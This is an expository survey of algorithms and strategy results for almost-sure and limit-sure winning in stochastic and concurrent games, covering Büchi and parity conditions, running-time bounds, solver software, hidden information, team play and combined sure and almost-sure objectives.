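De Alfaro and Henzinger give a variant of the game in which almost-sure winning takes unlimited memory. In this variant, "wet" leads back to the hill, and player 1 must get home infinitely often but get wet only finitely often. Player 1 can run with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, where k is the number of times it has got home or got wet so far. The expected number of times it gets wet is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 1, so it almost surely gets wet only finitely often and wins with probability one. With a memoryless strategy, it wins with probability zero.

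### When simple strategies suffice

*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) proves that, for reachability and every ε > 0, player 1 has a memoryless strategy within ε of the best possible result. *From Local To Global Optimality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2023) collects the results for the other conditions. An optimal strategy is one that attains the value exactly.

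| Condition | Does an optimal strategy always exist? | Memory for an optimal strategy, if there is one | Memory to come within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | yes | none | none |
| reachability | no | none | none |
| Büchi | no | none | unlimited |
| co-Büchi | no | unlimited | none |
| parity | no | unlimited | unlimited |

"Unlimited" means that some games require unlimited memory. The co-Büchi row has the same two memory entries as the Büchi row, but swapped. In an example from the 2022 paper, a co-Büchi game has value 1/2, and player 1 can attain that value with unlimited memory but not with a memoryless strategy.

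Designers may prefer games in which simple strategies always suffice. Bordais and colleagues look for such games by examining each state's table of moves separately. The table for Skirmish has the outcomes "again", "progress" and "disaster". If "progress" ends the game with a win, the memoryless strategy that runs with probability ε wins with probability 1 − ε. If "progress" is only one visit to the target and the play then returns, the same strategy has value 0, because only disaster can end the play.

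Their condition for Büchi games generalises this comparison. They place a table in every possible surrounding, in which some outcomes end the game with a given probability of winning and the others lead back, with or without a visit to the target. For each small ε, player 1 needs one distribution that passes the following check against every move of player 2:

- If some of player 1's possible moves end the game, they must win with average probability within ε of the value.
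- If none of them ends the game, at least one must have a positive probability of visiting the target.

If the tables at all non-target states meet this condition, memoryless strategies come within ε of the value from every state. For each table that violates it, there is a Büchi game in which memoryless strategies do not suffice, even though the players have no real choice at any other state. A program can check the condition, but relying on this check can rule out designs that would have worked, because a table that violates the condition may still be harmless in a particular game.

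If every table in a Büchi or co-Büchi game has at most two different outcomes, both players have memoryless optimal strategies. This covers left-or-right, where each throw either hits or leads to another round. The table for Skirmish has three outcomes, the smallest number for which this guarantee can fail. The 2023 paper extends the approach to parity conditions and shows that the requirement on the tables becomes strictly harder to meet as the number of priorities grows.

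### Strategies with limited precision

The winning strategies for hide-or-run also need arbitrarily small probabilities. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* examines how much worse player 1 does if every probability must be a fraction with denominator at most b. For b = 100, player 1 either never runs or runs with probability at least 0.01 in some round, and player 2 can throw in the first such round, so player 1 cannot guarantee winning with probability above 0.99, even with unlimited memory.

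With a fixed bound b, winning limit-surely is equivalent to winning almost surely for every parity condition. Player 1 can then win in either sense only where a memoryless strategy that chooses uniformly among some of player 1's moves wins with probability one.

Suppose instead that each strategy has some bound on its precision, but player 1 may choose a strategy with a larger bound to reduce its risk. It can then win the original hide-or-run limit-surely, and for all parity conditions memoryless strategies do as well as strategies with unlimited memory. The same holds if the probabilities are arbitrary but the memory is finite. The Büchi version of hide-or-run requires both unlimited memory and unlimited precision.

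A controller that draws one 32-bit random number per round cannot produce a positive probability below 2⁻³². With ε = 0.01, εₖ falls below this limit on the 26th trip. If the controller then stops running, it never gets home against an opponent who waits. If it keeps running with probability 2⁻³², an opponent who always throws will hit it with probability one, after about four billion further trips on average.

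## Running time and available software

The procedures for almost-sure winning delete states in passes. Each pass takes linear time, as the safety check does, so the total running time depends on the number of passes.

In 2000, de Alfaro and Henzinger gave the bounds below for concurrent games. N is the size of the game, again the sum of the sizes of all the supports. A co-Büchi condition requires the play to visit the states outside a given set only finitely often. All bounds omit constant factors.

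| Condition | Surely | Almost surely | Limit-surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | N | N | N |
| reachability | N | N² | N² |
| Büchi | N² | N² | N² |
| co-Büchi | N² | N³ | N³ |

The exponents in the running times come from how deeply the fixed-point formulas are nested. A single fixed point takes linear time, and each further one adds an outer loop that runs for at most about as many rounds as there are states. Almost-sure reachability needs two nested fixed points and almost-sure co-Büchi needs three. For a parity condition with 2k priorities, the bound is N²ᵏ for winning surely and N²ᵏ⁺¹ for the other two grades.

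Co-Büchi conditions, where player 1 wants the play to eventually stay in a set F, need a third fixed point because a round can go wrong in two ways. A success brings the play closer to a place where player 1 can keep it in F forever. A failure takes it out of the winning set, and a nuisance leads to a state outside F from which player 1 can try again. Player 1 can tolerate nuisances as long as a success is always at least some fixed fraction as likely as a nuisance. If each round is a success or a nuisance with probability 1/2 each, there is one nuisance on average before the next success, and an endless run of nuisances has probability zero. The formula has one set for each of the three outcomes. Anand and colleagues point out that two fixed points are enough in turn-based games.

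### Two meanings of "quadratic"

Later papers write n for the number of states and m for the number of edges. In a turn-based game, N equals m. Since every state has between 1 and n edges, m lies between n and n².

Authors who call an algorithm quadratic may therefore mean very different things. In a game with 1,000 states and 100 edges per state, m is 100,000, and the bounds in use come to:

| Bound | Steps |
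|---|---|
| m² (the bound of 2000, for a turn-based game) | 10,000,000,000 |
| n·m | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 1,000,000 |

For a game with n states and m edges, the deletion procedure needs at most about n passes over the edges, so n·m is the more accurate bound. If every state has an edge to every other state, m is about n², so an algorithm that is quadratic in the number of states is linear in the size of the game.

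### A game that needs many passes

In the following game, the number of passes grows with the number of states. Player 1 starts at h₃ and wants to reach g. At each state hᵢ it can wait, which leads back to hᵢ, or go to the chance state qᵢ. From qᵢ, chance moves to g or to hᵢ₋₁. Because h₀ is a sink, player 1 has three attempts and loses if all of them fail.

| Pass | Hopeless state | Other state deleted | States left |
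|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₀ | q₁ | h₁, q₂, h₂, q₃, h₃, g |
| 2 | h₁ | q₂ | h₂, q₃, h₃, g |
| 3 | h₂ | q₃ | h₃, g |
| 4 | h₃ | none | g |
| 5 | none | none | g |

Pass 1 keeps h₁ because player 1 can still reach g from there through q₁ and can avoid h₀ by waiting. Once q₁ is deleted, player 1 can only wait at h₁, so pass 2 deletes h₁ and q₂. Each later pass does the same one level up. With fair coins, player 1 reaches g from h₃ with probability 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, but g is the only state from which it wins with probability one.

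With k levels instead of three, the game has 2k + 2 states and 4k + 2 edges and needs k + 2 passes. Each pass except the last two removes four edges. A program that scans all remaining edges in every pass scans 14 + 10 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 33 edges for three levels and about two million for 1,000 levels, although the larger game has only 4,002 edges.

This game has no player 2, so an opponent does not cause the slow progress. Chatterjee and colleagues report in their average-case paper that the bound n·m is tight for the classical procedure even on Markov decision processes.

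### From n·m to n²

The best known bound for Büchi games without chance was n·m for a long time, up to logarithmic factors. Chatterjee and Henzinger lowered it to n².

The classical procedure computes player 1's attractor to the targets in every pass. This means going through nearly all remaining edges, even if the pass then deletes only two states. Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm looks for the states to delete in thinned-out copies of the graph and starts with the thinnest. Copy i contains the edge from u to v if at least one of these conditions holds:

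- u has at most 2ⁱ outgoing edges;
- the edge is among the first 2ⁱ on the list of v's incoming edges, which starts with the edges from player 2's non-target states.

Each condition admits at most 2ⁱ·n edges, so copy i has at most 2ⁱ⁺¹·n.

In each copy, the algorithm looks for a set S that contains no target and in which player 2 can keep the play. This could lead to a mistake if player 1 had an edge out of S that is missing from the copy, so the algorithm treats every player 1 state with more than 2ⁱ edges as a target, which keeps it out of S. It does the same with player 2 states that have no edge left in the copy. Player 2's other missing edges don't cause mistakes, because player 2 needs only one edge that stays in S, and every edge in the copy is also in the full graph. If copy i contains no such set, the algorithm moves to copy i + 1. The last copy is the full graph.

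The method saves time because a set that shows up only in a thick copy must be large. Suppose the algorithm finds S in copy i but found nothing in copy i − 1. Then copy i − 1 lacked something that S needs, and there are two possibilities:

- Some state of player 1 in S has more than 2ⁱ⁻¹ edges. They all lead to states in S.
- Copy i − 1 lacked player 2's edge into some state v of S. Then at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ other edges into v come earlier on v's list, and they all start at non-target states of player 2. These states must be in S too, because player 2 could move from them into S.

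Either way, S has at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ states. Copies 1 to i together have fewer than 2ⁱ⁺²·n edges, so the search takes at most about 8n steps for each state that the algorithm then deletes. The algorithm can delete at most n states, so these searches take time of order n² in total. The final search, which finds nothing, also takes time of order n², so the whole algorithm does too.

If a game has 100 edges per state, n² is a hundredth of n·m. The slow family above has only about two edges per state, so there is no gain. For such sparse games, an older method with the bound n²/log n is slightly better.

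#### Games with chance and simultaneous moves

With the translation that removes chance states, the new algorithm also finds the almost-sure winning set of a turn-based Büchi game with chance states in n² time.

For concurrent games, Chatterjee and Henzinger use the translation by Jurdziński and colleagues and assume a fixed limit on the number of moves per state. They lower the bound on running time from the number of states times the number of transitions, which can be as large as n³ for n states, to n². The limit on moves matters because the translated game, as originally defined, has an extra state for every pair of moves.

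Chatterjee and Henzinger state the same bound for limit-sure winning. But the translation gives only the almost-sure winning set, which differs from the limit-sure winning set in the Büchi version of hide-or-run, so their argument does not cover the limit-sure case.

#### Updating the answer after a change

Designers often change a system step by step, adding or removing choices for player 1. Chatterjee and Henzinger also describe algorithms that update the winning set of a Büchi game without chance after each change, one for a series of deletions and one for a series of insertions. The deletion algorithm keeps a level for every state. Deleting edges of player 1 can only raise levels, and no level can rise more than about n times, so the whole series takes at most n·m steps. If the series is long, this averages n steps per deletion, compared with n² for solving the game again each time.

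*Rabin Games Revisited* (2026) still uses the classical iteration, applying it to games that a player can win either by reaching one set of states once or by visiting another infinitely often. The iteration shrinks the second set until the player can force a visit to the first set or a return to the shrunken second set from every state left in it. The running time is the number of states times the size of the game.

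### Faster methods without an opponent

Markov decision processes, which have no player 2, allow faster algorithms. Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger reached a running time of m·√m in 2003, and the n² algorithm also applies. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018), the smaller of the two was still the best known bound.

The fastest methods use end components. An end component is a set of states that no chance move leaves and in which player 1 can get from any state to any other without leaving. Player 1 can therefore stay in an end component forever and visit all its states infinitely often with probability one. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. In the slow family, the maximal end components are {g}, {h₀}, {h₁} and so on, and the chance states belong to none.

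Once we know the maximal end components, checking almost-sure reachability takes linear time:

1. Merge each end component into one state of player 1, keep its edges to other states and drop the edges inside it.
2. Treat every merged state without a target and without remaining edges as forbidden.
3. Run the safety procedure.

This works because the only end components left are the targets and the dead ends, so the play almost surely ends in one of them. Player 1 then reaches the target with probability one if and only if it can avoid the dead ends. In the slow family, merging removes the option to wait, and h₀ becomes a dead end. The safety procedure then deletes q₁, h₁, q₂, h₂ and so on in one run instead of k + 2 passes.

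For a Büchi condition, we use all end components that contain a Büchi target as the reachability target. Player 1 can reach one of these components and then visit its Büchi target infinitely often.

The remaining step is to find the end components. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) starts with the groups of states that can all reach each other and have no edge leaving the group. Each such group is a maximal end component. The method removes these groups, together with the states from which chance can force the play into them, and repeats this on the rest of the graph. In the slow family, the first round removes g, h₀ and all the chance states, and the second removes the remaining states, each of which is a group by itself.

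Other graphs may need many rounds, and searching for the groups from scratch in each round would again take about n·m time. The algorithm instead uses a data structure that keeps the groups up to date as states are removed. This reduces the total time to m, up to logarithmic factors, on average over the algorithm's random choices. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* proves this bound for almost-sure reachability and shows how to maintain the end components while a designer deletes player 1's edges.

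#### The average case

The classical procedure is usually much faster than its worst case if we choose the graph at random. Chatterjee and colleagues proved this for Markov decision processes with Büchi conditions in two models:

- If every state has a small fixed number of edges to randomly chosen states, the procedure needs at most about log n passes on average and linear time in total.
- If each possible edge exists independently with probability at least c·log(n)/n for some c > 2, it needs a constant number of passes on average, and again linear time.

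If all graphs are equally likely, the probability that the procedure needs more than a constant number of passes is below (3/4)ⁿ. For n = 100, this is less than one in a trillion.

Graphs in the slow family contain a long chain of states where waiting looks safe until the next state down the chain disappears. Random graphs almost never contain such a chain, but a designer might build one on purpose, for example to model a limited number of retries. The average-case results are therefore a poor guide to the running time on any particular design.

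### Computing with sets instead of states

A system with 100 yes-or-no variables can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. Symbolic algorithms instead store a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that encodes a formula over the variables, and compute the predecessors of the whole set in one operation. The usual measure of their efficiency is the number of such operations, called symbolic steps. An attractor takes up to n steps, because each step might add only one state, and the classical procedure for Markov decision processes takes up to n².

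Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives*, reduced this to n·√m. After the first pass, a state can lose its last path to the target only because earlier deletions removed edges. The algorithm therefore remembers which states have lost an edge since its last full search:

- If there are at least √m such states, it searches backwards from the targets through the whole graph. This happens at most about √m times, because the graph has only m edges to lose.
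- If there are fewer, it searches forwards from all of them at the same pace, until one search has explored everything it can reach without meeting a target. All states found in this search are hopeless. The other searches have done no more work than this one, so the total cost is at most √m times the cost of the successful search.

The researchers compared it with the classical procedure, both in symbolic form:

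| States | Steps, classical | Steps, new | Seconds, classical | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30,731 | 3,478 | 78.8 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 103,977 | 6,622 | 563.7 | 40.3 |
| 20,000 | 306,015 | 12,010 | 3,974.4 | 186.4 |

The new algorithm was 8 times as fast on the smallest graphs and 21 times as fast on the largest. Most random graphs gave trivial problems, so the researchers picked graphs on which all the algorithms needed many steps and then generated similar ones. Even the largest graphs were small, with 20,000 states and 40,000 edges. A program that lists all the states would need at most 20,000 · 40,000 = 800 million simple steps for them, which takes seconds. Symbolic methods are useful when a short formula describes a huge set, which this experiment did not test.

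Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version that identifies winning states as it runs, whereas the other algorithms identify the winning set only at the end. This version may stop early if the question concerns a single starting state. To find the whole winning set of the largest graphs, it took 217.4 seconds, compared with 186.4 seconds for the other new algorithm.

If m is close to n², then n·√m is no better than n². The method also stores up to about √m sets at once, while the classical one stores a constant number. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, 2021) describes an algorithm that finds the almost-sure winning set of a Markov decision process for parity conditions, which include Büchi conditions. For any chosen ε between 0 and 1/2, it takes about n²⁻ᵋ steps, regardless of m, and stores about nᵋ sets, up to logarithmic factors. For a million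 states and ε = 1/2, that is roughly a billion steps and a thousand sets, compared with a trillion steps for the classical method.

### Reasons to expect no much faster algorithm

No one has proved that Büchi games need time n², but there is good evidence for a similar lower bound under the harder generalised Büchi condition, which requires the play to visit each of k target sets infinitely often. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) shows that an algorithm that solves these games in time n³⁻ᵋ or (k·n²)¹⁻ᵋ, for any ε > 0, would refute standard conjectures about finding triangles in graphs and multiplying Boolean matrices. This result applies to "combinatorial" algorithms, which do not use fast algebraic matrix multiplication.

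The proof turns the search for a triangle in a graph into a game. A triangle is three vertices that are all joined to each other. The game has a starting state and four copies of the graph's vertices, and player 2 makes all the moves. Player 2 goes from the start to some vertex in copy 1, follows edges of the graph through copies 2 and 3 to copy 4, and returns to the start. For each vertex v, one target set contains everything in copies 1 and 4 except the copies of v.

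If a, b and c form a triangle, player 2 can repeat the tour from a through b and c back to a forever. The play then never visits the target set of a, so player 1 loses. If there is no triangle, every tour ends at a different vertex from where it began, so it visits all the target sets and player 1 wins. An algorithm that solves the game therefore also detects triangles. The game has 4n + 1 states and n target sets, so an algorithm that runs in much less than k·n² time would detect triangles in much less than n³ time.

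The argument needs many target sets and does not apply to a Büchi condition with only one.

Solving reachability games without chance is PTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Splitting the work among many processors is therefore unlikely to make the linear-time attractor computation dramatically faster in every case.

### Software for turn-based games

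The widely used probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm handle Markov decision processes and run graph checks before computing probabilities. GIST, a research tool from 2010, solves the qualitative problem for turn-based games with chance by translating them into games without chance.

A 2016 solver in the model checker IscasMC works directly on the game with chance. It handles parity conditions with a recursive procedure that deletes parts of the game and solves the rest. For a Büchi condition, this becomes the deletion procedure described earlier. The solver's developers tested it on a game in which two robots take turns moving on a square grid. A robot can move one field, or try to move two and succeed with probability 1/2. The controlled robot has to visit marked zones with probability one, in a certain order or without entering other zones, whatever the other robot does.

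The number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, because a state records the positions of both robots. The largest game that the solver handled had more than 90 million states. Solving it took 38 seconds on a desktop computer, with 12 gigabytes of memory available to the tool. Building the game took longer than solving it.

The experiments also show that translating chance away has a price, although it only increases the size of the game by a modest factor. On a grid 24 fields wide, with a condition about reaching some zones and avoiding others, the three approaches took:

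| Method | Translation | Solving |
|---|---|---|
| directly on the game with chance | none | 11 seconds |
| translation, then the classical recursive algorithm | 79 seconds | 40 seconds |
| translation, then an algorithm with a better worst-case bound | 79 seconds | not finished after 30 minutes |

The direct method's worst-case running time is exponential in the number of priorities, but the games tested had at most five priorities, and the solver never needed more than five recursive calls. To find the states from which a set can be reached with probability one, the developers used the classical method with the bound n·m, although they knew of the n² algorithm. In a smaller test, on a game about two investors and a share price with up to 1.5 million states, the direct solver and the classical algorithm on the translated game took one or two seconds.

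These results come from two families of examples, and the robots' game does not force many passes as the slow family does.

### Software for concurrent games

There are fewer tools for simultaneous moves. Anand and colleagues surveyed them in 2026:

| Tool | What it does for concurrent games |
|---|---|
| PRISM-games | stochastic games, but no Büchi or co-Büchi conditions |
| GAVS+ | reachability only |
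| Mocha | properties in a logic of what groups of players can enforce, but apparently no longer available |
| Praline, MCMAS, EVE | check for equilibria in which no player randomises |

Tools of the last kind cannot find player 1's winning strategy in a game like left-or-right, which requires a coin toss.

Anand and colleagues' prototype, ConSTel, handles Büchi and co-Büchi conditions and computes templates instead of single strategies. It is written in Python and accepts only games without chance transitions. The researchers ran it on their 171 converted games and ran PeSTel, an older tool that computes templates for turn-based games, on the original versions. PeSTel was often orders of magnitude faster, especially on the larger games. They attribute this partly to the programming language and partly to the greater difficulty of concurrent games, but the comparison can't separate the two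 causes.

The tests also covered a limited range of game sizes. The conversion failed on very large games, which the researchers left out, and the four games used to test combined conditions had 26 to 55 states and at most 1,228 transitions.

For a larger concurrent Büchi game, or one with chance transitions, a user can implement the translation by Jurdziński and colleagues and pass the result to a solver for turn-based games without chance.

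## Hidden information, teams, combined conditions and average reward

The polynomial running times in the previous section assume that both players see the current state, and that player 1 chooses alone and has to meet only one condition, with few priorities. Without these assumptions the search usually takes much longer, and in some games the graph alone no longer determines the answer.

### When the players cannot see the state

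A walker, player 1, starts at one of two forks, L or R, with probability 1/2 each. At L the left path leads home and the right path leads into a swamp. At R the paths are swapped. The reachability procedure keeps both forks because each has a path home. But in fog the walker cannot tell the forks apart, so it must go left with the same probability at both, and it gets home with probability 1/2 whatever that probability is.

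The procedure fails because it selects moves for each state separately. A player who cannot see the state must select moves for the set of states they consider possible, here {L, R}. Suppose the walker can also wait, and the fog lifts with probability 0.1 in every round. Then the set almost surely shrinks to {L} or {R} eventually, and the walker gets home with probability one.

*Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) studies concurrent games in which both players may lack information. Each player sees only which group of look-alike states the play is in, and knows its own past moves but not the opponent's. A player's knowledge is the set of states it considers possible. After each round, player 1 finds every state that could follow from a state in the old set, given its own move and any move player 2 might have made, and keeps those that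 match what it now sees. This update uses only the supports of the transition distributions, not the exact probabilities.

If player 1 can win a reachability or Büchi condition almost surely, it can do so by choosing uniformly at random among the moves that are certain to lead to a winning knowledge set. The strategy is the same as in concurrent games with full information, except that knowledge sets replace states. Player 1 needs to remember only its current knowledge.

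Finding the winning knowledge sets takes the most computation, because player 2 is uncertain too. Testing a strategy of player 1 means finding out whether player 2 can avoid the target with positive probability. Player 2 may do this by moving at random for a few rounds, then betting that it has reached a particular state from which it could avoid the target forever, and playing accordingly. Gripon and Serre give an example with two such states that look the same to player 2, where no single strategy is safe in both. Betting on one of them succeeds with probability 1/4. A careful player 2 must also keep track of what player 1 might know, so its own knowledge sets contain pairs of a state and a knowledge set of player 1.

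The algorithm tests every strategy of the uniform kind. With five look-alike states and two moves, there are 31 non-empty knowledge sets and three possible lists of moves for each, so there are 3³¹ strategies, or about 600 trillion. The total time is doubly exponential in the number of states.

Gripon and Serre also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, by turning a long computation into a game. The players choose some of the computation's steps, and player 2 writes out the contents of an exponentially large memory after each step:

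- Player 2 could cheat, so player 1 secretly marks one memory cell and later checks whether player 2 updated it correctly.
- Player 1 cannot remember the cell's whole address and could cheat about it, so player 2 secretly marks one bit of the address and checks that bit.
- Player 1 may restart the computation whenever it likes.

If the computation accepts, player 2 can avoid defeat only by cheating, and player 1 almost surely catches the cheating. If it does not accept, player 1 can win only by cheating, and player 2 catches the cheating with positive probability. Solving the game therefore determines whether the computation accepts, and some computations of this kind need doubly exponential time.

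Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert independently obtained similar results in 2009 for a closely related model, according to Gripon and Serre, and also examined games in which one player knows more than the other. The conference version of Gripon and Serre's paper also allowed players who do not observe their own moves. Chatterjee and Doyen found that the constructions for this case were wrong, and the revised version omits that case.

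#### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Some questions about hidden information are undecidable even without an opponent. Suppose that player 1 plays only against chance and cannot tell the states apart. A deterministic strategy is then an infinite list of moves. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved in 2008 that no algorithm can decide whether some list makes the game visit the target infinitely often with positive probability. They stated this for probabilistic Büchi automata, which read an infinite list of symbols and change state at random. Such an automaton accepts a list if its run visits the target infinitely often with positive probability, so the undecidable question is whether it accepts any list.

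The same is true of winning a co-Büchi condition with probability one. A list wins with probability one exactly if the automaton rejects it. For every such automaton we can construct another that accepts exactly the rejected lists, so an algorithm for the co-Büchi question would also answer the question about acceptance. Randomising does not help player 1 here, because it could toss all its coins in advance, and if the resulting random list wins with probability one, so does some fixed list.

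For a single player against chance, the following questions have an algorithm:

| Condition | With probability one | With positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| safety | yes | yes |
| reachability | yes | yes |
| Büchi | yes | no |
| co-Büchi | no | yes |

One reason for the two negative entries is that the exact probabilities start to matter. Imagine a machine that player 1 cannot see into. Each time player 1 waits, an empty machine fills with probability 1 − λ. If player 1 presses the button on a full machine, this counts as a visit to the target and empties the machine. If it presses the button on an empty machine, the machine breaks for good. If player 1 waits kᵢ rounds before the i-th press, every press succeeds with probability

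(1 − λ^k₁)(1 − λ^k₂)(1 − λ^k₃) ...,

which is positive exactly if the numbers λ^kᵢ have a finite sum. Let kᵢ be log₂(i + 1), rounded up. For λ = 1/4 the i-th number is at most 1/(i + 1)², so the sum is finite and player 1 wins with positive probability. For λ = 1/2 the i-th number is at least 1/(2(i + 1)), so the sum is infinite and the machine almost surely breaks. The list of moves and the supports are the same in both cases.

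Player 1 can avoid the problem in this game by waiting longer. For example, kᵢ = i works for every λ below one. But a list that succeeds on a machine with parameter λ and fails on one with parameter 1/2 exists only if λ is below 1/2. The automata can express both requirements together, so in some games the answer itself depends on λ.

### Teams whose members randomise separately

Two robots want to move an object through a sliding door. In each round both choose left or right, and an opponent opens one side. If the robots choose the open side, they win. If both choose the closed side, they try again. If they choose different sides, the object breaks. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to show what a team loses when its members share no source of randomness hidden from the opponent.

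If the robots share a coin that the opponent cannot see, they can always choose the same side as each other, so they win with probability one, like player 1 in left-or-right.

Without it, suppose the robots go left with probabilities x and y, each tossing a private coin. The opponent opens the side that the robots are less likely to choose together, so they get through with probability

w = min(xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)).

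The object breaks with probability x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). This is at least 2√(xy(1 − x)(1 − y)), because a sum of two non-negative numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The square root is at least w, so in every round the object is at least twice as likely to break as to get through, and the team wins with probability at most 1/3. If the team members use fair private coins, they win with probability exactly 1/3.

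The order in which the sides fix their strategies now also affects the value, unlike in the two-player games above. If the opponent had to commit first, both robots could always go to the side that is more likely to be open. They would never break the object and would win with probability one. Brice and colleagues give 1/2 for this case, but that is only the guarantee for a single round.

The procedure for concurrent games keeps every safe move of player 1 and chooses uniformly among them. This fails for a team because whether a robot's move is safe depends on what its partner does. Going left or right is safe only if the partner is certain to go the same way, so a team that keeps both options can break the object. There may be many incompatible lists of moves, and the team has to choose one.

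Brice and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team can reach a target almost surely is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would give such methods for every problem in NP, including many for which none is known. A solution consists of a winning set, a list of moves for each team member at each state, and ranks like those in the certificates above. Memoryless strategies are enough, and the check depends only on which moves have positive probability, not on the exact probabilities.

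The proof of hardness starts from the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other, known as a clique. In each round, two team members each name a vertex and a number from 1 to k, and the opponent names two numbers. If the team's numbers differ from the opponent's, they play again. If they match, the game ends, and the team wins in two cases:

- the two numbers are equal and the members named the same vertex;
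- the two numbers differ and the members named vertices that are joined.

If the graph has a clique of size k, the team members agree beforehand on a numbering of its vertices. Each then picks a number at random and names the matching vertex. They win with probability one, after k² rounds on average. If no such clique exists, the team wins with probability at most 3/4. The game has only three states, so the difficulty comes from the choice of moves.

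Brice and colleagues' program uses a solver for logical formulas for the search, and it solved games with more than 97,000 transitions within ten minutes. All the almost-sure tests used one kind of pursuit game, because the team's other two examples had no interesting almost-sure strategies.

Winning a safety condition almost surely is as easy as before. It requires no randomising, so we can treat the team as one player. How to decide whether a team can reach a target limit-surely is still an open problem.

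### General parity conditions

A parity condition requires the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even, and may need more than the two priorities of a Büchi condition. In the game with eight states, let g have priority 1, h priority 2 and all other states priority 3. Player 1 now loses if the play returns to g infinitely often. Player 1 wins almost surely from a, r, g and h by moving from a to r until the play reaches g, then moving to h and staying there.

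In a turn-based game the graph still determines the answer. Both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, and fixing them leaves a Markov chain. A finite chain almost surely enters a group of states that can all reach each other and that no edge leaves, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. The edges alone determine these groups. Player 1 wins almost surely if the lowest priority in every group that the play can reach is even. With the strategy just described, the only group that the play can reach is {h}.

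A good strategy for player 1 therefore proves that the answer is "yes", and a good strategy for player 2 proves that it is "no". A computer can check either strategy in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP ∩ co-NP. Finding a good strategy is harder, because each further priority adds a loop to the fixed-point method.

This difficulty does not arise in weak parity games, where the most important priority visited, even once, decides the winner. *Lasso Games* (2026) recalls that computing attractors repeatedly solves these games in polynomial time. In an ordinary parity game, a player must also be able to keep returning to a good priority without visiting a worse one infinitely often.

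We can remove the chance states as we did for Büchi conditions. Berthon and colleagues note that the fast algorithms for parity games without chance then answer the almost-sure question too. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues, gave the first of these algorithms in 2017. It takes about n^(log₂ d + 6) steps for n states and d priorities, so the exponent is 10 when there are 16 priorities. The bound is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with d.

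In late 2026 it was still unsettled whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presented an algorithm based on a new type of attractor and gave its running time as n²(n + m) for n states and m edges. A correct proof would settle the question, but researchers have not treated it as closed. In January 2026, *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* still stated that no polynomial-time algorithm was known.

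*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the manuscripts on theoretical computer science and related fields, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Bounds of this kind were already known for parity games. The algorithm for mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over an average reward, is an advance because the earlier quasi-polynomial methods for parity games did not carry over.

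### One condition surely and another almost surely

A sender can attempt each delivery over a network, which succeeds with probability 1/2, or use a messenger on foot, who always succeeds. The sender must deliver infinitely many messages on every possible play and, with probability one, use the messenger only finitely often.

Always using the messenger meets the first condition surely, and always using the network meets the second, but the sender needs one strategy for both. Combining the two conditions into one does not help. The combination cannot be won surely, because the network might fail every time, and winning it almost surely is too weak, because the first condition must hold surely.

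The sender can succeed by trying the network up to i times for message i and calling the messenger if every try fails. Message i arrives after at most i + 1 attempts, so the first condition holds surely. The sender calls the messenger for message i with probability 1/2ⁱ, so the expected number of calls is 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 1, and the sender almost surely calls the messenger only finitely often.

This strategy has to count without limit. If a sender with finite memory delivers surely, there is some number N such that it never fails more than N times in a row before calling the messenger. The probability of a call is then at least 1/2ᴺ for every message, so the sender almost surely calls the messenger infinitely often. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) uses a game of the same form to show that infinite memory can be necessary even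 without an opponent.

Adding a sure condition also makes winning limit-surely different from winning almost surely, even in a Markov decision process, unlike in the simpler games. Suppose the sender must surely deliver a message and would like never to use the messenger. If it tries the network N times first, it needs the messenger with probability only 1/2ᴺ. It cannot reduce this probability to zero, because it must eventually call the messenger if the network keeps failing.

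Chatterjee and Piterman proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether player 1, in a turn-based game with chance and two parity conditions, can win one condition surely and the other almost surely. When the answer is no, a memoryless strategy for player 2 is a short proof of it. The problem is coNP-complete whether or not player 1's memory has to be finite, although the answer for a particular game may depend on that restriction, as it does for the sender.

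The obvious algorithm goes through all memoryless strategies of player 2. If player 2 owns 30 states with two edges each, there are about a billion of them, and the algorithm does not produce a strategy for player 1. The recursive algorithm from January 2026 computes the winning set by splitting the game into smaller games, and it also constructs player 1's strategy. Player 1 mostly follows a strategy that wins both conditions almost surely. Now and then it switches to one that wins the first condition surely, like the sender who calls the messenger, and it does so ever more rarely. The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, but its analysis gives better bounds when the number of priorities is limited:

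| Restriction | Complexity of the decision |
|---|---|
| none | coNP-complete |
| one of the conditions has a fixed number of priorities | in NP ∩ co-NP |
| both conditions have a fixed number of priorities | polynomial |

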